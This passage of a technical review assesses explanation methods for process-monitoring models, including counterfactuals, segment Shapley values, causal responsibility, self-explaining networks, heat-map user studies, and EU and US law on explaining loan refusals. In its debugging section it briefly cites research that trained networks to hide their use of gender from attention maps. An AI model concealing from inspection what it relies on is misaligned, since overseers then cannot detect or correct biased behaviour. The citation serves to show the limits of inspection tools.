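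Researchers have addressed this mainly for counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to a trace that would alter the prediction. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an estate agency whose model predicts that a rental negotiation will fail. The agency always runs an automated check before any manual one, and it contacts each applicant through a single channel. Some changes that lead the model to predict success put the manual check first or mix phone calls with text messages, so the altered traces describe negotiations that could not happen.

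Their method requires an analyst to write such rules in temporal logic. The rule about checks becomes

$$(\neg\,\text{manual check})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{automated check}$$

which means that no manual check occurs until an automated check has occurred, and that an automated check does occur. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts it only if it obeys the rule. A genetic algorithm then combines and mutates candidate traces and favours those that change the prediction with few edits. It uses the automaton to restrict the mutations, so every trace it returns obeys the rules.

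*Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) takes its rules from the log instead and penalises candidates that break them. This saves the analyst work, but the penalty only makes violations less likely and doesn't rule them out. A rule mined from a log may also reflect a coincidence. If clerks happened to check credit second in every recorded case, the method would penalise a legal trace in which they check it fourth.

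Restricting the changes also limits what an analyst can test. If every permitted trace contains a credit check, no permitted change removes it, so the method can't show whether the model depends on its presence. The analyst has to use a forbidden prefix to test whether skipping the check would change the model's prediction.

Exact explanations are possible when the rule to be explained is known. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) explain why a trace obeys or violates a temporal rule. For example, the trace *Submit application*, *Check credit*, *Make offer* obeys the rule that no offer comes before a credit check. The first two events together are one kind of explanation, because keeping them fixed guarantees that the trace obeys the rule, whatever the third event is. Each of them alone is a second kind, because changing it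 can produce a violation. Fionda and colleagues show how the two kinds are related and compute them for real event logs. Their method explains a known formula, but nobody has such a formula for what a trained transformer computes.

### Shapley values for segments of a trace

Shapley values take a lot of computation for long traces, and a list of 30 separate scores is hard to read. In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (July 2026), Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues proposed cutting each trace into segments and calculating one value per segment. With eight segments instead of 30 events, the number of subsets falls from about a billion to 256.

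Their algorithm cuts at rare transitions between activities. It estimates from the log how often each activity directly follows another, and gives a transition with probability $T$ a penalty of $-\ln T$. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. Cutting at a transition replaces its penalty with a fixed one, which lowers the total only if the transition is rare. On simulated loan cases with known boundaries, the algorithm found the boundaries with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.87.

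Sahatova and colleagues explained LSTMs that predicted the outcomes of cases from their first 30 events, called the prefix. On BPIC17, a later log from the same bank as BPIC12, the LSTM predicted whether an application would end in acceptance or cancellation. They replaced the highest-ranked events or segments, up to 40% of the prefix, and measured the change in the model's score relative to its original value. They repeated this with the rest of the prefix. If the ranking is faithful, the score should change a lot in the first test and little in the second.

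| Units on BPIC17 | Predicted acceptance: important part, rest | Predicted cancellation: important part, rest |
|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.91, 0.53 | 0.83, 0.005 |
| Segments from an existing method | 1.35, 0.33 | 0.77, 0.005 |
| Segments cut at rare transitions | 1.28, 0.23 | 0.77, 0.008 |

Sahatova and colleagues concede that single events give slightly more faithful explanations. Their figures support this for predicted cancellations, but for predicted acceptances both kinds of segment did better than single events. The result for acceptances is uncertain because their scores start near zero, which makes relative changes large and highly variable between cases.

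They also used BPIC15, a log of building permits from a Dutch municipality. The log has 283 activities, and most transitions are rare, so the algorithm cut each prefix into about 13 segments of roughly two events. The segments differed from case to case, which left little to compare.

Although the segments follow the order of the process, the events that replace them do not. The method hides a segment by replacing each of its events with the same artificial event, which has the most common activity in the training data and average times. A hidden segment of four events therefore becomes the same activity four times in a row. If the process never repeats that activity, these Shapley values depend partly on the model's predictions for impossible traces.

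### Responsibility for a prediction

In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (August 2026), Yaacov, Blake and Chockler change events only in ways that give traces the process could produce. They build on actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular outcome. A set of events is a cause if changing all of them could have changed the prediction, possibly while holding certain other events at their original values, and if no smaller set would do. An event's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of events changed or held fixed for the smallest cause that contains it.

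In the example where either event suffices, the analyst has to change both *Check credit* and *Receive documents* to alter the prediction, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Where both events are needed, changing one is enough, so each has a responsibility of 1. The events' responsibility therefore differs between the two models, even though their Shapley values are the same.

The exact causes are unknown for a real process, so Yaacov and colleagues' program, AC4PM, approximates them:

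1. An LSTM trained on the log generates 100 traces similar to the one being explained. The program adds them to the training traces and obtains the predictor's output for all of them.
2. For each trace with a different prediction, the program finds the shortest beginning that always led to that prediction in this collection. The events that differ from the original within this beginning are a candidate cause.
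3. It discards a candidate if changing only some of those events also changed the prediction in another trace.
4. Each event receives a score of 1/(1 + size), using the smallest remaining candidate that contains it.

The scores in step 4 are lower than the definition implies (for example, 1/3 instead of 1/2 for a cause of two events), but the ranking stays the same.

A more serious simplification is that AC4PM never holds other events fixed. The theory needs this step to handle cases of preemption. In Yaacov and colleagues' example, a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. Without the reaction, the transfusion would still have killed them by raising their potassium level. The theory identifies the reaction as the cause by holding fixed that the potassium did not kill them. Without this step, AC4PM can't handle such cases in general.

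The researchers tested AC4PM on 22 datasets from nine logs, including loan applications, hospital records and traffic fines. A simple feed-forward network and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, made the predictions. For each dataset, the researchers explained ten correct predictions ten times each and compared AC4PM with LIME and KernelSHAP on stability and size. Stability means that repeated runs give similar explanations. Size is the share of the trace that must be included before all cases in the data with the same values get the same prediction.

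| Result over 22 datasets | Feed-forward network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AC4PM alone had the most stable explanations | 13 | 7 |
| AC4PM alone had the smallest explanations | 18 | 14 |
| KernelSHAP ran out of memory | 12 | 12 |

Yaacov and colleagues describe AC4PM's explanations as generally more stable and concise. This is largely true compared with LIME for the feed-forward network. But for XGBoost, KernelSHAP's explanations were smaller than AC4PM's on seven of the ten datasets where KernelSHAP finished, and more stable on eight. AC4PM's lead therefore depends heavily on the datasets that KernelSHAP couldn't process. AC4PM was also slow on long traces, taking 12 to 27 seconds per explanation on the BPIC12 loan datasets, compared with two to three for LIME, and up to 11 minutes on a hospital log.

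An explanation can be stable and small but still wrong. A program that always highlights the last event would score perfectly on stability, as it would on continuity. Small explanations are also easy to obtain when most traces are unique. One building-permit dataset has 577 traces with 576 different sequences, so a few events may be enough to single out one case. The explanation then passes trivially, because there are no other cases whose predictions could differ. Yaacov and colleagues plan to test AC4PM against known explanations, which would be much better evidence.

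### Networks trained to give sufficient explanations

Instead of explaining a finished model, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, trained an LSTM to produce an explanation along with each prediction of the next activity. The explanation is a set $S$ of input values meant to be sufficient, so that the predicted activity stays the same when the other values change. Formally, for random inputs $z$ that agree with the original input $x$ on $S$,

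$$\Pr\big[\text{prediction}(z) = \text{prediction}(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen level of certainty.

During training, the network processes each prefix twice. The first time, it predicts the next activity and its time, and gives every input value a number between 0 and 1. Values with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation. The program then replaces all the others with random ones and runs the network again. The training loss has four parts:

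$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{activity}} + \mathcal L_{\text{time}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,\mathcal L_{\text{size}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises a prediction in the second run that differs from the first, and $\mathcal L_{\text{size}}$ penalises large explanations. Without $\mathcal L_{\text{size}}$, the network could select the whole input, which is always sufficient.

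Bassan and colleagues compared the network with Anchors, which searches for sufficient sets after training, and gave Anchors ten minutes per prediction.

| Log | Sufficient explanations, self-explaining network | With a smaller size penalty | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk | 41% | 74% | 16% |
| BPIC12 (work items) | 64% | 64% | 4% |
| BPIC13 incidents | 48% | 61% | 2% |
| BPIC17 offers | 67% | 81% | 9% |

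The percentages for Anchors include predictions without an explanation as failures. The network needed at most about 0.005 seconds per explanation, while Anchors took between 18 and 291 seconds on average. Accuracy changed little on most logs, but it fell from 75.5% to about 72% on BPIC17 offers.

The network's loss penalises insufficient explanations but does not guarantee sufficiency for any single prediction, and between 19% and 59% of the explanations failed the check. The check used randomly drawn replacement values, so passing it doesn't prove that every possible replacement would leave the prediction unchanged. It also favoured the self-explaining network, whose training included randomly altered inputs, unlike that of the network Anchors explained.

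A set that passes may still omit events the model used. In the example where either event suffices, *Check credit* and *Receive documents* are each a sufficient set, but the network would report only one. The definition also concerns only which activity is most probable, so the probability of *Make offer* could fall from 0.90 to 0.40 and the set would still pass, provided no other activity exceeded 0.40.

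Others fit a mask to each case after training to find the important inputs. Pasquadibisceglie, Scaringi and colleagues, in *Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Next-Activity Prediction*, do this for PROPHET, a graph network that uses attention to predict the next activity. They explain its predictions with masks that weaken individual events, attributes and links, rather than with its attention weights. In their example, two invoice cases share the same four activities but continue differently. The masks highlight differences in timing. They present the masks as illustrations and don't report how much the prediction changes when the highlighted inputs are removed.

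### A cause of the prediction is not a cause of the outcome

Like attention maps, all these methods describe the model. They can show that a prediction depends on an event, but not that changing the event in the real process would change the outcome.

Suppose a bank calls only the customers who hesitate over an offer. Of these customers, 40% accept, but only 30% would accept without a call. Of the other customers, 60% accept. The log contains the calls but not the hesitation, so a well-trained model predicts acceptance with a probability of 0.40 after *Call customer* and 0.60 without it. Deleting the call from the input therefore raises the predicted probability by 0.20. This correctly describes the model, but if the bank stopped calling, acceptance among hesitant customers would fall from 40% to 30%.

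Shapley values would also show the call lowering the predicted chance of acceptance, and a counterfactual explanation might suggest leaving the call out. Restricting counterfactuals to permitted traces would not prevent this, since the bank's rules allow a case without a call. AC4PM could identify the call as a cause, but only of the prediction. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction for attribution methods in general. They argue that the results describe real causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

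Readers could easily make this mistake with the BPIC17 results. Sahatova and colleagues found that repeated offers made the model more likely to predict cancellation, and they suggest this could reveal a bottleneck. But customers who are likely to cancel may also be the ones who ask for several offers, in which case limiting offers would not keep them. To find out, the bank would have to limit offers for a randomly chosen group of customers and compare their cancellation rate with that of the rest.

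## What a business can conclude from an attention map

A bank can have good reason to trust a model's prediction without having any reason to trust the attention map shown beside it. The reverse also happens, so a manager has to judge the two separately.

### Trust in the prediction and in its explanation

A business can judge whether to trust a model's predictions by their accuracy, calibration and stability. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Calibration means that the predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. If the model gives *Make offer* a probability of 0.80 for 500 applications, about 400 of them should receive an offer. Stability means that the model remains accurate and well calibrated month after month, including after the bank changes its forms or rules. An analyst can measure all three by comparing past predictions with what happened later,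 without looking inside the network.

If the bank only wants to know how many offers its staff will write next week, calibrated probabilities are enough, whichever events they depended on. But they can still be wrong for individual cases. Suppose half of the 500 applicants applied online and 90% of them receive offers, compared with 70% of those who applied at a branch. Giving every applicant a probability of 0.80 correctly predicts 400 offers in total, but it is too low for online applicants and too high for branch applicants.

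An explanation needs different evidence, which is that the prediction changes in the way the explanation implies. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the bank abolished the step *Call employer* in March, and a model trained on last year's log now predicts rejection for every application without it. Adding the call back to the prefix raises the probability of an offer, which confirms that the missing call was responsible. The explanation is useful because it identifies why the predictions are wrong. Mondal and Jagtap likewise list calibrated uncertainty and interpretable decisions as separate components of a transformer's trustworthiness.

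### What people do with heat maps

An explanation might still help people judge when to rely on a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, who had no background in deep learning. The model was a neural network that identified bird species from images. Akula and Zhu randomly assigned the participants to nine groups. One group saw only images and predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps of the important parts of each image, produced by a different method for each group. The other three groups saw explanations based on concepts (such as stripes), on contrasts, or on how the image would have to change for the model to decide differently.

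The participants then judged which images the model would classify correctly. Suppose it gets 80 images right and 20 wrong. Someone who expects it to succeed on 60 of the 80 and fail on 5 of the 20 has a "justified positive trust" of 75% and a "justified negative trust" of 25%. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. Someone who expects the model to be right on every image would score 100% and 0%, which gives the same sum.

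Participants with heat maps did not differ significantly in trust or reliance from those without any explanation. Those who saw concepts or counterfactual images did significantly better than those with heat maps. The participants also rated the explanations from 0 to 9:

| Rating | Five heat-map methods | Three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.5–2.1 | 6.1–7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 1.1–2.4 | 6.0–8.1 |
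| Appropriate detail | 1.5–3.4 | 6.5–6.9 |
| Confidence | 2.8–4.8 | 4.1–5.3 |
| Understandability | 3.1–4.5 | 5.3–5.5 |
| Accuracy | 2.9–4.1 | 4.9–5.2 |

Akula and Zhu found no significant differences in the last three rows. In another test, participants compared the reliability of three networks of different quality that had all made the same correct predictions. Heat maps did not help them recognise the better networks.

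The title is stronger than the experiment justifies, because none of the heat maps showed a transformer's attention weights. Two of the five methods were LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers often use instead of attention weights. Akula and Zhu chose images because they considered heat maps faithful for images, so their result suggests that even a faithful heat map may not help its users. This evidence is tentative, since the paper tabulates only the satisfaction ratings, and with about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

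In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts sorted research articles by study design, for example into systematic reviews and randomised trials, with the help of a transformer and its own attention weights. The model was accurate, but the experts did not find the weights particularly helpful. They preferred brighter text or a coloured background to bars, although the length of a bar conveys a number more precisely. If the display affects how helpful the weights seem, a software vendor can make a map more convincing without changing the model.

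Studies with process analysts have tested explanations other than attention maps. In *Interpretability in Predictive Process Monitoring Using Process Models* (2025), experts judged a tool that displays each activity's influence on a diagram of the process. They responded favourably in interviews and questionnaires, which is evidence that the explanations were plausible. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) notes that very few studies in this field examine whether explanations are effective, as opposed to understandable. In its experiment, 179 participants accepted or rejected loan applications with the help of AI predictions, and the researchers varied the style of explanation and how accurate the AI appeared. Apparently nobody has run such an experiment on attention maps with process analysts.

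### Looking for faults in the model

Mondal and Jagtap observe that attention weights remain a common debugging tool despite the dispute over what they explain. In debugging, a misleading map wastes only some of an analyst's time. The map does establish which items the model *attended to*, and that is enough to raise a suspicion. A large weight on padding may come from a mistake in preparing the data. A large weight on *Archive file*, in a model that should predict the bank's decision, may mean that the model's input contains the answer, as in the leaks that Velioglu and colleagues found.

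To confirm the fault, the analyst has to show by an intervention that the model *used* the item, then remove the item from the training data, retrain the model, and test its performance.

A model can be at fault even when its attention map shows nothing suspicious. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, trained networks to hide their use of gender from the map. To estimate how much a map misses, the analyst can also test items with small weights. Suppose the map leads to 20 suspicious items, and 5 of them turn out to be faults. The analyst then tests a random 20 of the 200 items with small weights and finds 2 faults. At that rate, the 200 items would include about 20 faults, four times as many as the map helped to find.

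### Changing how a running case is handled

If staff prioritize applications that the model predicts will be late, they are acting on the prediction, so its calibration matters more than its explanation. If they instead change the event that the map highlights, they are relying on a claim about how the real process works.

Suppose the map highlights *Receive documents* in applications that are heading for an offer, and a manager wants to remind applicants to send their documents sooner. Even if the prediction depends on this event, applicants who send their documents promptly may be more determined to get the loan. The bank would therefore have to test the reminders on a random half of its applicants. Suppose 62% of the reminded applicants receive an offer, compared with 58% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five with 500 people in each group, but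 almost never with 5,000.

Some decisions also require that the model has *learned* the process. If the manager uses the model to compare two possible next steps, and clerks rarely take one of them at that point, the model has to predict well for unfamiliar prefixes. The bank can get evidence of this by testing the model on variants withheld from training, but not from an attention map. After the bank changes its procedure, it has to measure accuracy and calibration again, because new cases no longer resemble the training log.

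### Giving a customer the reason for a refusal

A refused applicant needs to know what counted against their own application, so the bank must show that the decision used a particular piece of information and that this information counted against them. The bank doesn't have to show that the model has learned the whole process, or that the information causes people to miss repayments.

The loan model in this example is a poor source of reasons for refusing a loan, because it predicts what the bank will do next. A high probability of *Reject* means that the bank usually rejected similar cases. If a loan officer refuses the application on other grounds, those grounds are the reason. If the officer refuses because of the prediction, the bank is repeating its past decisions without examining the applicant's finances. An attention map doesn't help in either case, because it can display only activity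 names. It could at most highlight *Check credit*, a step that successful applicants also go through.

### European law

In the leading EU case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

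In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in this position have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges added that a national court could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result.

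An attention map on its own would probably fail this test. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, and a weight does not establish that the model used the item. Like the statement about equal weighting, a map lists weights without showing how they led to the result. The judges suggested an intervention instead, which means changing the data and reporting what happens to the decision. A bank could use a map to choose which data to change first, but the customer would need to know how the change affected the decision.

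The bank also can't withhold everything by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA held that an automated score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A company may therefore still have the duty even if an officer signs the refusal.

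The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), these include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals. A model that only schedules clerks' work probably wouldn't fit this description. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the affected person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An attention map does not describe the system's role, which depends on what the officer did with the prediction. It could help identify the main elements only if tests confirmed that the highlighted items mattered. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR remains the main rule for fully automated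 refusals.

It is unclear when Article 86 will matter in practice. Its listed starting date is 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the article unchanged. But the regulation postpones the requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. The postponed part includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems until then. Systems already in service by that date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and it is debatable whether retraining on a newer log would count.

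Another EU duty begins sooner, on 20 November 2026, when member states must start applying a new consumer credit directive (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if it is not fully automated. This intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. An untested attention map would be as weak an explanation here as under the GDPR.

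### US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance on AI, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), confirmed that this duty applies even when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre, but this did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, which impose the duty.

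The CFPB wrote in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that choosing reasons from a standard checklist is sufficient for lenders only if the reasons are specific and indicate the principal reasons for the refusal.

A map of activity names can't supply such reasons. A map of data fields, like the one in the Traceformer, comes closer because a letter to the customer can name a field such as the credit score. But attention weights are never negative, so even the largest weight doesn't show whether the field helped or hurt the applicant. The lender would have to replace the field's value to confirm that the refusal depended on it, then state what about the value was unfavourable.

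### An audit of the loan model

The following audit uses invented numbers. The bank allows an offer only if a credit check took place at some step before *Review file*. The model receives only activity names and predicts the next activity from the last position. For the application from the first example, it gives *Make offer* a probability of 0.80, and *Check credit* has a weight of 0.60 in the attention map.

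The analyst first checks the model's predictions on 1,000 applications from the three months after training. In 970 of them, clerks ran the credit check second. The model gave *Make offer* a probability of about 0.80 in these cases, and 776 received an offer, so it is well calibrated and 80% accurate on them. In the other 30, clerks ran the check fourth, and the model was right in only 6. Its overall accuracy is still 78.2% because late checks are so rare.

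To test the map, the analyst first checks whether the model used the highlighted event to make its prediction. The analyst does this by replacing one event at a time with an activity that occurs at the same point in other applications.

| Event replaced | Attention weight | Probability of *Make offer* afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit application | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Check credit | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
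| Request documents | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Receive documents | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Review file | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The map passes because the event with the largest weight also matters most. The same is true in 261 of 300 other applications (87%, compared with 20% for a random guess among five events). The lower weights are less reliable, since *Review file* matters more than *Receive documents* but has a smaller weight. The map also highlights *Check credit* in nearly all 300 applications, so it provides little information about how the applications differ.

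The second test asks whether the weight on *Check credit* is evidence that the model has learned the bank's rule. The analyst constructs 100 prefixes of each of three kinds:

| Prefix | Does the rule allow an offer? | Average probability of *Make offer* | Event with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check second | Yes | 0.80 | Check credit |
| Credit check fourth | Yes | 0.38 | Request documents, now second |
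| Identity check second, no credit check | No | 0.35 | Check identity |

The map fails this test. When the credit check comes late, the model treats the application almost as if it had no credit check, and the largest weight stays on the second event, whatever that event is. The manager who saw *Check credit* highlighted could not have known this from one map, because the credit check was the second event in that application.

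The model's overall accuracy would fall from 78% to 56% if the bank reorganised its work so that clerks ran 40% of credit checks fourth, assuming the model stayed 80% accurate on early checks and 20% accurate on late ones. Until such a change, the bank can use the predictions to plan staff work, and it can count late checks each week to detect the change. After a change, the bank should retrain the model on applications that follow the new order and repeat the second test before relying on the model's predictions.
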